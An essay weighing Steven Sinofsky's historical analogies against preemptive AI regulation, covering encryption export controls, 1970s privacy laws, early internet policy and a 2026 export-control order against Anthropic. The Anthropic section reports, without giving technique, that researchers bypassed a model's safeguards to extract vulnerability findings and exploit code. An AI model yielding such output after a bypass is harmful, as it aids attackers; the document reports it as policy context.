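# Steven Sinofsky's historical analogies against preemptive AI safety regulation

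## Sinofsky's argument and the history of the personal computer

Steven Sinofsky, an American software executive and essayist, opposes preemptive regulation of artificial intelligence, meaning rules that a government imposes before anyone has shown that the harm they address occurs. His case is mostly historical. He argues that personal computers, the internet and encryption all alarmed people when they were new, and that the United States did best where officials left the inventors alone.

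Sinofsky spent 23 years at Microsoft, according to E-Commerce Times' *Former Windows Boss Sinofsky Resurfaces in VC World*. He led six versions of Office, became president of the Windows division in 2009 and left in November 2012. He is now a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies. The firm still used that title for him in April 2026, in a16z's *What Running Windows at Microsoft Taught Steven Sinofsky About Apple* (2026). A board partner represents the firm on the boards of companies it has funded but is not a full-time member of the firm, as he explained in CRN's *Former Windows Chief Sinofsky Joins VC Firm Andreessen Horowitz*. The firm also campaigns on AI law. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, promoted its principle of regulating harmful uses of AI and leaving research and development alone in The Cognitive Revolution's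 *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. Sinofsky therefore has a tie to a firm that gains if his view prevails, which is a reason to check his history, though it could still be right.

### The 2023 executive order

Sinofsky first set out the argument in reply to Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 actions that the order assigned to over 50 federal bodies, in eight policy areas ranging from security and competition to civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Most of the order set tasks for agencies. For instance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems, and the State Department and Homeland Security had 90 days to streamline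 visas for people coming to work on AI.

A much smaller part bound private developers directly. Section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to make companies building "dual-use foundation models" report to the government. These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies had to disclose their training plans, the steps they took to protect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. An interim compute threshold, based on the amount of calculation used in training, determined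 which models were covered. Section 4.2 did not cap the size of a model or require a license to train one.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) includes his letter to Congress confirming the revocation. A further order, in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Sinofsky had complained in 2023 that presidents routinely undo each other's orders, as happened here, and that nobody can build well under the constant threat of a reorganization.

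### The argument in steps

The fullest statement comes from Sinofsky (2023), in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, which he published within days of the order, and he restated parts of it in 2026. He does not number his steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. Alarm accompanies every new technology. Novelists, filmmakers and academics warned about computers, networks and databases, and in his words "somehow optimism prevailed".
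2. Early rules freeze a design that nobody yet understands. He imagines officials who limit spreadsheets to 255 rows because the biggest spreadsheets of the day have 255 rows.
3. Incumbents write those rules. The result is regulatory capture: rules shaped by, and serving, the established companies they are meant to restrain.
4. Society can deal with harms as they appear and become known. When Microsoft began its "Trustworthy Computing" campaign, the PC was already 20 years old and engineers knew how it failed.
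5. The burden of proof therefore lies on those who want rules. They must demonstrate harm, and a worry is no substitute for a demonstration.

The opposing view is the precautionary principle, which holds that possible serious harm justifies restriction before there is proof. It came up in *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a discussion of AI regulation on a16z's podcast. The principle has stronger and weaker versions, and the force of Sinofsky's argument depends on which one he is attacking. The weak version says that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for doing nothing. Sinofsky mostly attacks the strong version, which requires whoever makes a product to prove it safe before selling it. He describes his opponents as people who think industry should not move until it can prove a product "both good and safe", and he calls section 4 of Biden's order a "guilty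 until proven innocent" view of technology. But a duty to report test results is much closer to the weak version, because a company could comply and go on training.

Sinofsky also overstates his general point when he writes that with a preemptive mindset we would "definitely" not have had the 20th century. Some 20th-century regulation was preemptive. Since 1938 American law has required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before they sell a new drug. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used that law to hold up thalidomide because she found the evidence thin, before doctors had linked the drug to birth defects. The United States escaped most of a disaster that struck thousands of families in Europe. Drug approval also delays medicines that turn out to work, so the example doesn't show that AI needs the same treatment. It does show that a list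 of false alarms is selective, because people also raised alarms about things that proved terrible. Alarm about AI is therefore not enough to establish whether it will prove harmless or terrible.

Sinofsky gives better support for his conclusion that, because early rules are clumsy, regulators should wait. He asks what would have happened if someone had forced all software to accept security updates in 1990. Engineers then lacked the connections and testing tools to do it reliably, so the rule would have demanded something impossible. He thinks a rule against AI "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce with apparent confidence, would have been just as pointless in 2023. His argument counts against mandating a result that nobody knows how to achieve, but it has little force against asking companies what they have found. Waiting for the PC's faults to appear also allowed damage.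 In *Hardcore Software*, his serialized memoir of the period, Sinofsky recalls "waves of crippling global software viruses". Companies and users recovered, but the advice to wait is weaker where recovery is less likely.

Sinofsky's 2023 essay relies most on its claim of regulatory capture, for which it has the weakest evidence. He says he has no idea where the order's technical thresholds came from, but offers as "a good guess" the executives who had been testifying before Congress. He points to 29 senior officials who would oversee AI and says only the largest companies could cope with so many. The number is right, since Harris and Jaikaran list 28 members of the White House council that the order created, plus its chair. But that council existed to coordinate federal policy, and companies did not need its members' approval. Harris and Jaikaran also note that the reporting threshold was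 above most models then in use, so few newcomers would have met it soon. A threshold designed to burden small rivals would have been lower. Sinofsky's answer is that the big companies chose numbers that would not get in their own way. That would make the rule harmless to incumbents, but it doesn't show that the rule would hurt their competitors.

Sinofsky could fairly say that reporting was only the start. The order also told officials to take steps to mandate safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and he predicted that agencies would soon send the White House many proposals to curtail AI. The order was revoked too early to show how far agencies would have gone. The theory of capture applies to the motives of anyone with money at stake in the outcome, including investors who want fewer rules.

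Another problem with Sinofsky's argument is that much of Biden's order was not preemptive. In it, Biden cites discrimination in hiring, housing and health care as a problem AI had already made worse. Sinofsky replies that such discrimination was already illegal, which bears on whether new rules were needed but concedes that the harm was known.

### Microprocessors, databases and the privacy laws of the 1970s

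Sinofsky imagines applying early rules to older inventions to show what those rules would have done. In one example, someone worries when microprocessors first appear that "electronic calculators" will do arithmetic faster than the best humans. Mathematicians might lose their jobs, or an enemy might calculate faster than the United States could. So the government limits how fast a chip may run, or how large a number it may compute. In his database example, officials fear machines that hold more knowledge than any person and retrieve it instantly. They let only IBM build large databases. Everyone else must stay under a size limit or follow rules too expensive for a small company, which IBM helps write.

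Both stories work as warnings. A limit on clock speed would have been a disaster, and it would have done nothing for the mathematicians. Their weakness is that Sinofsky invents the bad rules he argues against. He insists that "these are not fantasies" and that many people would have loved such limits, but he cites films, books and university debates rather than any bill or draft regulation. The US government did restrict *exports* of fast computers during the Cold War, but it left manufacturers free to build them. The analogy also fits 2023 loosely. A closer parallel to Biden's order would be a rule requiring the makers of the very fastest chips to tell the Commerce Department what they were building and what their tests had found. That might have been a nuisance, or the beginning of something worse, but it would not have stopped the microprocessor.

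Another problem with the database story is that Congress passed laws about databases before the personal computer had a market, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 and the Privacy Act in 1974. Sinofsky mentions neither law. He summarizes the period by saying that government "regulated problems we knew about not inventions we hoped to not have", so it matters whether these laws responded to known abuses or feared ones.

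The Fair Credit Reporting Act responded to harms that were already known. By the late 1960s, credit bureaus and investigation companies held files on tens of millions of Americans. The Retail Credit Company, now Equifax, sent investigators to ask neighbors about a person's drinking and domestic life. In hearings from 1968 onward, Congress heard about people who had lost credit, insurance or jobs because of false entries in files they were not allowed to see. The Act gave people the right to learn what their files contained and to dispute it, restricted who could obtain a report, and limited how long most damaging entries could stay in one. The bureaus were moving to computers at the time, which made the matter more urgent, but much of the abuse involved paper files and gossip.

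The Privacy Act was partly a response to real abuses and partly a precaution. The Army had kept files on civilian protesters, and the Nixon White House had tried to use tax records against its enemies. But the specific worry about computers went beyond the evidence. In 1972 Alan Westin and Michael Baker, who had studied computerized record-keeping for the National Academy of Sciences, reported that organizations had mostly transferred their existing files to computers and were not yet collecting much more about people than before. Congress still wrote in the Act's findings that computers had greatly magnified the harm to privacy that "can occur", a phrase that describes potential harm. The Act required federal agencies to disclose what systems of records they kept, let people see and correct their own entries, and limit the release of records. It did not cover private companies, but it set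 up a commission to study them.

The record partly supports Sinofsky's argument. The credit law is an example of the method he recommends, and the Privacy Act bound the government, which is where he says privacy law is most needed. But the Privacy Act also acted partly on a forecast, and the database industry did not suffer for it. Oracle released its first commercial database in 1979, five years after the Act. The scope of the rules seems to have mattered. Both laws governed what record-keepers did with information about people, and neither limited how large a database could be or who could build one. This gives some support to early rules about how a technology is used, but it is much weaker evidence about rules on how developers build it, which section 4.2 of Biden's order touched on.

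### Harvard and Cornell

In *Banning AI in Law School*, Sinofsky (2026) uses universities as an example of institutions that actually banned the computer. He was reminded of Harvard when the University of Chicago Law School barred phones and laptops from first-year classes as part of its AI strategy.

Two Harvard law students brought Osborne 1 computers, portable machines weighing about 25 pounds, to type their answers in a criminal law exam. As Sinofsky tells it, someone passed a note to the dean of students during the exam, the school scheduled a hearing, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story on its front page on March 23, 1982. The school then banned computers and word processors from exams. Within a few years computers were everywhere in law schools, and the ban looked absurd.

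Reporting from the time supports the outline of Sinofsky's account but differs in emphasis. Sinofsky says the school first worried about the unfair advantage of owning a computer, and he treats prewritten text as a longer-term speculation. In The Harvard Crimson's *Word Processors Worry Law School*, from March 1982, the assistant dean Mary Upton is already worried about both faster typing and "canned" answers in the machine's memory. A student, John Downer, called her objections "ludicrous", arguing that his speed still depended on his fingers and that nobody could predict the questions. Upton replied that a student could call up a whole course outline at the touch of a button, which would be cheating in a closed-book exam. The date of the ban is also uncertain. Sinofsky's account implies 1982, but LawNext's *Chronology of Legal Technology* (2010) lists it under 1983.

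The ban was also narrow. According to a Harvard Law School timeline, in 1982 the school co-founded a national center for computer-assisted legal teaching and had a committee overseeing the use of computers in instruction. Child's *Entering the Digital Age* dates the first word processors in Harvard's undergraduate houses to April 1983. Harvard was not unusually cautious about exams. A professor recalls in Marquette Law School's *Reminiscing About Legal Education* that students there wrote exams by hand in 1983 and could not bring even a typewriter.

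Sinofsky leaves out how the story ended, which is the most useful part. According to Harvard Law School, students in two professors' courses took exams on laptops in 1998, using software that blocked access to their notes. The school had allowed the laptops but kept its rule against stored answers. The State Bar of California did something similar for its licensing exam, where inspectors checked each word processor and rejected any with files in its memory. Upton's fear about typing speed looks misplaced now, but the fear about canned answers was reasonable enough that examiners guarded against them for years.

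Sinofsky takes his second case from his own experience at Cornell, where he arrived in 1983 with an Osborne computer. The freshman writing program was running an experiment that compared work written on word processors with work written on typewriters. His class shared two Wang word processors, which cost $10,000 each, with the other experimental sections. He had to ask a dean for permission to use his own computer and then find a printer that matched a typewriter's quality. The Wang machines were always overbooked because students wanted to compose on the screen, while the organizers had assumed they would draft on paper and book time to type up the result. Soon everyone was using a computer anyway, and he has found no sign that the program ever reported its results.

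The Cornell story rests on Sinofsky's memory alone, but it is the better of the two arguments. The people in charge had a sensible question and a plan for answering it, but still misread the tool because they pictured it doing the old job faster. Regulators can easily make that mistake about AI. But Cornell didn't ban anything; it ran a trial and let him use his computer, which is roughly what a cautious government might hope to do.

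Harvard's exam rule is fair evidence of how people in authority react to a strange machine, but weak evidence about the effects of regulation. The rule covered only an exam room, and Sinofsky says the same students used computers for everything else. An exam also exists to measure people under equal conditions, so limiting tools is part of its purpose, which is not true of an economy. If Harvard had been too lax, some grades would have been unfair. The dangers behind the 2023 reporting rules included help with biological weapons, which even Sinofsky called "worrisome and legitimate" concerns. The comparison does favor Sinofsky in one way, since a school can drop a foolish rule by the next term, while a national law covers everyone and is much harder to get rid of.

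### A thousand court cases

In the 2026 essay, Sinofsky also discusses lawyers who file briefs with citations that an AI system made up. He found a compilation of just over 1,000 cases in which a judge had noticed such citations, and he compares this with about 65 million new court cases a year. The ratio is 0.0015 percent, or one case in 65,000, which makes the problem seem negligible.

Dividing the 1,000 by the 65 million is the wrong calculation. The 1,000 is a running total and the 65 million is a single year's intake, which makes the problem look larger, but the other flaws are much bigger and make it look smaller. Most of the 65 million cases are minor matters such as traffic tickets, in which nobody files a legal brief, and many briefs are written without AI, so they can't contain AI-invented citations. The 1,000 also includes only the inventions that somebody caught. A judge or a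 client needs to know how often an AI-assisted brief contains an invented citation. To estimate that rate, one would divide the 1,000 by the number of AI-assisted briefs, and then divide again by the share of inventions that are caught.

Nobody has firm figures for these quantities. The percentages below are made up, only to show how much the answer changes. They assume one brief per case.

| Cases with a legal brief | Briefs written with AI | Inventions caught | Implied rate among AI-assisted briefs |
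|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 in 65,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | about 1 in 8,100 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 65 |

Sinofsky's figure is in the top row. The figure in the bottom row is a thousand times worse, and the same 1,000 cases are consistent with both. Detection is probably the hardest of the three to estimate, since a false citation is discovered only if an opponent or a judge looks it up, and in many small cases the other side has no lawyer to check.

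A high rate would not by itself justify a new AI law, because courts already punish lawyers for false citations. This is Sinofsky's main point. His better comparison is with lawyers who mislead judges without AI. He writes that most of the almost 1,800 federal judges encounter this at least once a year, which comes to more than 900 incidents annually. But dividing 900 by the same 65 million makes human dishonesty look negligible too, at about one case in 72,000, even though he describes it as "common".

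## Encryption export controls and limits on AI models

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, the US government limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could sell abroad, and Sinofsky thinks Biden's order repeats that mistake. These limits were real, unlike the caps on early microprocessor speed that he invented for another analogy. Encryption is the best of his historical parallels, although he gets an important fact about it wrong.

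### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s few people outside government used encryption, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was nearly alone in working on it. Then companies began linking their computers, and academics began publishing on ciphers. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) describes how the NSA tried to restrain this research and mostly failed. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications. But strong encryption products stayed on the Munitions List with tanks and missiles, and exporters generally needed government approval for each transaction, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

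From 1992, companies could export mass-market software with weak encryption fairly freely, provided its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, few enough for computers to try one after another. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke the encryption on a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser this way, using about 120 workstations for eight days. Netscape's American version had 128-bit keys, which would have taken him 2^88 times as long.

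In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet despite the export rules. According to Pessimists Archive's essay *Joe Biden Kicked Off the Encryption Wars*, which draws the same parallel with AI as Sinofsky, Zimmermann hurried to finish PGP because a 1991 Senate bill of Biden's threatened private email. Federal investigators pursued him for possible export violations from 1993 until 1996, when they dropped the case without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally carry abroad.

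In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with a warrant could obtain both halves and listen in. Foley writes that manufacturers agreed to build or sell Clipper products because the arrangement would open export markets, while researchers objected that a store of everyone's keys would attract hackers. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption. Few people used the chip, and the administration abandoned it.

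The 40-bit limit was losing support too. In a 1996 report to Congress, a National Research Council committee recommended free export of products with 56-bit keys. It also recommended raising the limit "periodically as technology evolves", Tech Monitor reported. Clinton moved commercial encryption off the Munitions List that November, but the Commerce Department still required licenses for most strong products. It relaxed the rule for 56-bit keys only if the exporter promised to develop a way for investigators to recover them. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that 56-bit keys were no longer secure by finding one in less than three days with a machine it had built for under $250,000.

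Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had meanwhile sued because the State Department wanted him to get a license before publishing an encryption program. A district judge ruled in his favor, and a divided appeals court upheld the decision on May 6, 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Writing for the court, Judge Fletcher (1999) found that Bernstein's source code was protected speech and that the export rules worked as a licensing system for publication. People still cite the ruling as the moment code became speech, but Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it on September 30, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

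That rehearing never took place because the government decided to loosen the rules. It announced the change in September 1999 and issued the new rules in January 2000. Companies could now export most retail products with keys of any length after one technical review, except to a few embargoed countries.

### Export was restricted, domestic use was not

Sinofsky writes that officials used language like that of Biden's order "to temporarily ban encryption", but they did not ban it. Throughout the 1990s, Americans could make, sell and use encryption of any strength at home, and the Clinton administration said it sought no law to restrict domestic use. Foley describes a chart that three policy scholars published in 1998, in which domestic controls stayed constant and export controls slowly loosened, while the proposals from both sides fluctuated widely. In 1997 a House committee approved a bill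 that would have required encryption products sold in the United States to give investigators access, but Congress never passed it.

His exaggeration has some basis. A company that had to weaken its product for foreign customers often found it simpler to sell everyone the weak version. Many Americans used Netscape's 40-bit browser because they had to prove they were entitled to the strong one before downloading it.

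### Three parallels with Biden's order

Sinofsky's first parallel is the language of national security. Biden's order justified its reporting rules by citing the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that evades human control. Sinofsky compares this to what officials once said about encryption, and wonders how an encyclopedia would have survived such reasoning. Officials did exaggerate in the 1990s. The FBI warned that encryption would blind its investigators, while an expert panel reported in 1994 that communications intelligence was "better than ever", in a passage Foley quotes. That history is a good reason to ask officials for evidence, but it has little bearing on whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon, which testers can investigate directly.

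Sinofsky also draws an analogy to how the government separated speech from products. Officials could not stop people from publishing an encryption method, so they targeted the packaged program. Sinofsky expected them to treat open-source AI models, which anyone can download, the same way. Biden's order only asked the Commerce Department for a report on such models, and in July 2024 the department advised against restricting them for the time being. The legal precedent is also weaker for AI. Fletcher reasoned that programmers read source code and exchange ideas in it, which nobody can do with a model's weights, and she declined to extend her ruling to all software. Still, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, expects the First Amendment to place real limits on state control of language models. The blogger Zvi quotes him at length in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

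Sinofsky's strongest parallel is between the order's compute thresholds and the old rules on key length, which both set fixed numbers. The order covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, meaning additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a fragment of text), so a model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because a small specialized model might be dangerous in biology. The reporting rule for computing clusters started at 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

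Sinofsky thinks hard-coded limits age badly because programmers find ways around them. The threshold of 10^26 operations did age, in two ways. The computing power used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, and by outside estimates several had passed the threshold by 2025. Developers also kept finding ways to get the same ability from less training, so a model below the threshold could match an earlier one above it. If the computation needed for a given ability halves each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take an eighth of that in three years.

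The order partly addressed this problem by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to replace its interim numbers and update them regularly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests regulating large developers instead of particular models, which would avoid fixing a number for each model. California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable models of their time) combines the two approaches. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but applies the heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The revenue test also weakens Sinofsky's suspicion that incumbents pick thresholds to suit themselves, because it places the heaviest duties on incumbents.

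### Export limits on fast computers

In the same essay, Sinofsky says that many officials would have loved to treat computers as "munitions", and that fortunately this did not happen. Export rules came close, however. Limits on exporting fast computers remained after the Cold War, and officials set them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under rules that took effect in 1996, companies needed a license to sell computers faster than 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China, Russia and dozens of other countries, or faster than 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there.

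Ordinary computers soon reached the limits. In 1999 Apple ran an ad that showed its Power Mac G4 surrounded by tanks and boasted that the government classed it as a weapon. Officials raised the limits repeatedly, and by 2002 the limit for those countries was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996.

| Numerical limit | Effect of exceeding it | What happened to the number |
|---|---|---|
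| 40-bit keys in exported software | The exporter needed a license for each transaction | Officials allowed 56 bits on conditions from late 1996, and any length for most retail products from 2000 |
| 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as China | The exporter needed a license | Officials raised it to 190,000 by 2002 |
| 10^26 operations in training | The developer had to report to the Commerce Department | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

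The speed limits support Sinofsky's point that such numbers go out of date within a few years. They fit less well with his larger claim that computing flourished because government left it alone. The American computer industry grew enormously while exporters were under these limits, probably because officials kept raising them and never applied them at home. The 10^26 threshold was milder than either older limit, since crossing it triggered only a report.

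### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In 2026, an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone used export controls much more harshly. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

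The reason was a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had tested eight other models, several of them much weaker, and that all eight could produce the exploit. The company had every reason to play the matter down, but outsiders could check its claim, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic also said that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that had led to harm.

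The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights or source code, so it is unclear what Anthropic exported. The relevant rule treats showing source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export but exempts object code, the compiled form that computers run. Sinofsky described the opposite distinction, in which the compiled product was what officials could control. Members of Congress questioned the order in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on June 18, and a legal technology company sued on June 23.

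The matter ended before any court ruled on it. On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were back the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, and Spencer Fane notes that its letter set no criteria for reimposing them and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

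The export control directive to Anthropic is the best evidence for Sinofsky's fear that officials will invoke national security to stop a technology before it has hurt anyone. But Biden's reporting rules had ended long before, so they can't have caused it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Fortune (2026) that the government was right to act on an urgent risk but found it had only one tool, export control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* likewise suggests that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have nothing to use except private, one-off orders. More reporting alone might not have helped, because the government had taken part in testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. There was no agreed standard for when a flaw justifies a recall. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a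 fair and open process.

### Distillation and government control

Sinofsky returned to these subjects in two essays later that year. In the summary of *Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is*, dated July 23, 2026, he calls recent attempts to involve the government in distillation (training one model on another's outputs) "short-sighted" and the arguments for them technically weak. The day before, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its K3 model by distilling Fable on an industrial scale, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

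Sinofsky is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it standard in the industry and notes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones. The complaint in Washington is mostly about taking outputs without permission. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were extracting abilities from American models. How much they gain is less clear, and Sokhansanj argues that policymakers should find out before they add restrictions. Distillation also exposes a weakness in compute thresholds, since a developer can get some of the results of an expensive training run without repeating it.

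In the summary of his other essay, *Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…* (September 29, 2026), Sinofsky says the US government has a history of controlling technology and also abusing it, with encryption as an example. The record supports him on encryption. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Whittaker (2024) writes that in 2000, just after the export rules loosened, the NSA began a secret program to access companies' data and undermine their encryption. The agency allegedly paid the security firm RSA $10 million to put a weakness in its software.

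Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, draws a different lesson from the same history. She thinks campaigners were right to free encryption but wrong to see government as the only threat. The Clinton administration also left companies free to collect personal data, and the companies built a business on surveillance that government agencies could later use.

### How far the analogy holds

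An unrestricted AI model could do a kind of damage that PGP never could. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and although it can hide a criminal's messages, it can't be used to break into a bank. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In December 2026 the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). But restricting a model can also do harm, because the same skills help defenders, who lost access to both models in June.

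AI models are also easier to control in practice than encryption was. One programmer could write PGP, and copies were free, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of scarce chips. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the government can have the model switched off within hours. This advantage disappears once a developer publishes the weights, because downloading them is almost as easy as downloading PGP. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, and they treat the release as a response. Training such a model takes much longer than a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. But the order did give foreign customers a reason to want a model that Washington could not turn off.

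Whether the encryption controls failed depends on what officials wanted from them. They did not keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. PGP spread anyway, and foreign companies built their own products from published American designs. The controls also left ordinary users with breakable software. In 2015, long after the rules had stopped requiring export-grade encryption, researchers found that many websites still supported it and that attackers could trick them into using it.

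Yet the NSA could benefit greatly without stopping every cryptographer, as long as most people's software had weak encryption or none, which was the case for much of the 1990s. Foley notes that American companies had little incentive to develop strong products they could not sell abroad, and Whittaker also describes government control as a serious obstacle to the wide use of encryption. The controls therefore probably delayed strong encryption by several years. How much useful intelligence the agency collected in that time is secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the benefit outweighed the harm. The controls were also not the only cause of delay, since the big email providers still did not make PGP a standard feature after 1999.

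The dispute over chip exports to China also depends on the distinction between stopping a technology and slowing it. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the controls a failure because Chinese developers have narrowed the gap. A separate Just Security analysis finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and attributes this partly to America's advantage in computing power. Both could be right, since the gap could have shrunk and still be wider than it would have been without the controls. Seven months could be enough to repair a good deal of vulnerable software, if the people responsible for it use the time.

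## Early internet policy and the Microsoft antitrust case

The internet is Sinofsky's main example of a technology that officials sensibly left alone. He writes in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* that nobody in its early days thought the highest levels of government urgently needed to govern it. He imagines officials who fear an all-knowing network and limit the size of data packets or the number of computers that may connect. Such limits would have been ruinous, and American officials imposed none. But they did pay for the network, choose its technical standard, and make rules that kept the telephone company from blocking it.

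### Government and the early internet

The Defense Department's research agency funded ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, which linked its first two computers in 1969. The department required every computer on the network to switch to TCP/IP, a new set of protocols, on January 1, 1983. The National Science Foundation required the same protocols on NSFNET, the network it built in the 1980s to connect universities. It also barred most commercial traffic from NSFNET's backbone until Congress loosened the restriction in 1992. Private networks had taken over by 1995, and the foundation shut the backbone down.

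Sinofsky acknowledges the public funding and praises the agencies of that era for inventing things, and funding is not regulation. But the early mandate to use TCP/IP was the kind of technical decision he expects officials to get wrong, and it turned out very well. It helped that officials relied on the engineers who had designed the protocols and that the mandate covered only the government's own networks. The ban on commercial traffic supports his case better, because it delayed business use.

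The telephone rules mattered at least as much, because most people first reached the internet over a phone line. For decades AT&T barred customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made it accept the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to the phone network. From the mid-1970s any manufacturer that met the FCC's technical standards could sell equipment, including modems, without AT&T's consent.

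The FCC applied the same idea to services in its 1980 *Computer II* decision, which left companies that processed data over phone lines almost unregulated. AT&T, however, could offer such services only through a separate subsidiary and had to lease its lines to competitors on the same terms. In 1983 the FCC also excused data services from the per-minute fees that long-distance carriers paid to local phone companies, which is why Americans could later stay online for hours for the price of a local call.

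*Computer II* was largely preemptive regulation, and it helped. The FCC had some basis for concern because it had seen AT&T obstruct other firms' equipment, but the rule mostly protected an industry that barely existed from discrimination that AT&T had hardly had a chance to practice. It was also the reverse of regulatory capture, because it restrained AT&T, the incumbent, so that newcomers would not need its permission.

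Section 230, which Congress passed in February 1996, was another early rule that helped. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable as the publisher of a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Under Section 230, a service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post, with exceptions for matters such as federal crimes and copyright. Most of the companies that benefited did not exist yet. The law also hurt people defamed by strangers online, since they often could not sue the website.

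*Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson that endorses Sinofsky's view of Biden's order, calls Section 230 the most important piece of regulation in the internet's history. Section 230 gave websites a protection that newspapers lacked, and the FCC gave internet providers better terms than it gave long-distance carriers. Sinofsky objects to treating AI differently from other technology, and both policies are hard to reconcile with his claim that this is "exactly what did not happen with the Internet".

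The same 1996 law contained the best evidence for Sinofsky's side. Its Communications Decency Act provisions set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly sending "indecent" material to minors online or displaying "patently offensive" material where they could see it. The Supreme Court struck these provisions down in *Reno v. ACLU* in June 1997, finding them vague and noting that most noncommercial sites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age. Congress had required something the technology of the day could not do, and Sinofsky says the same of a rule against hallucinations. Lower courts had blocked enforcement from the start, so the provisions did little damage.

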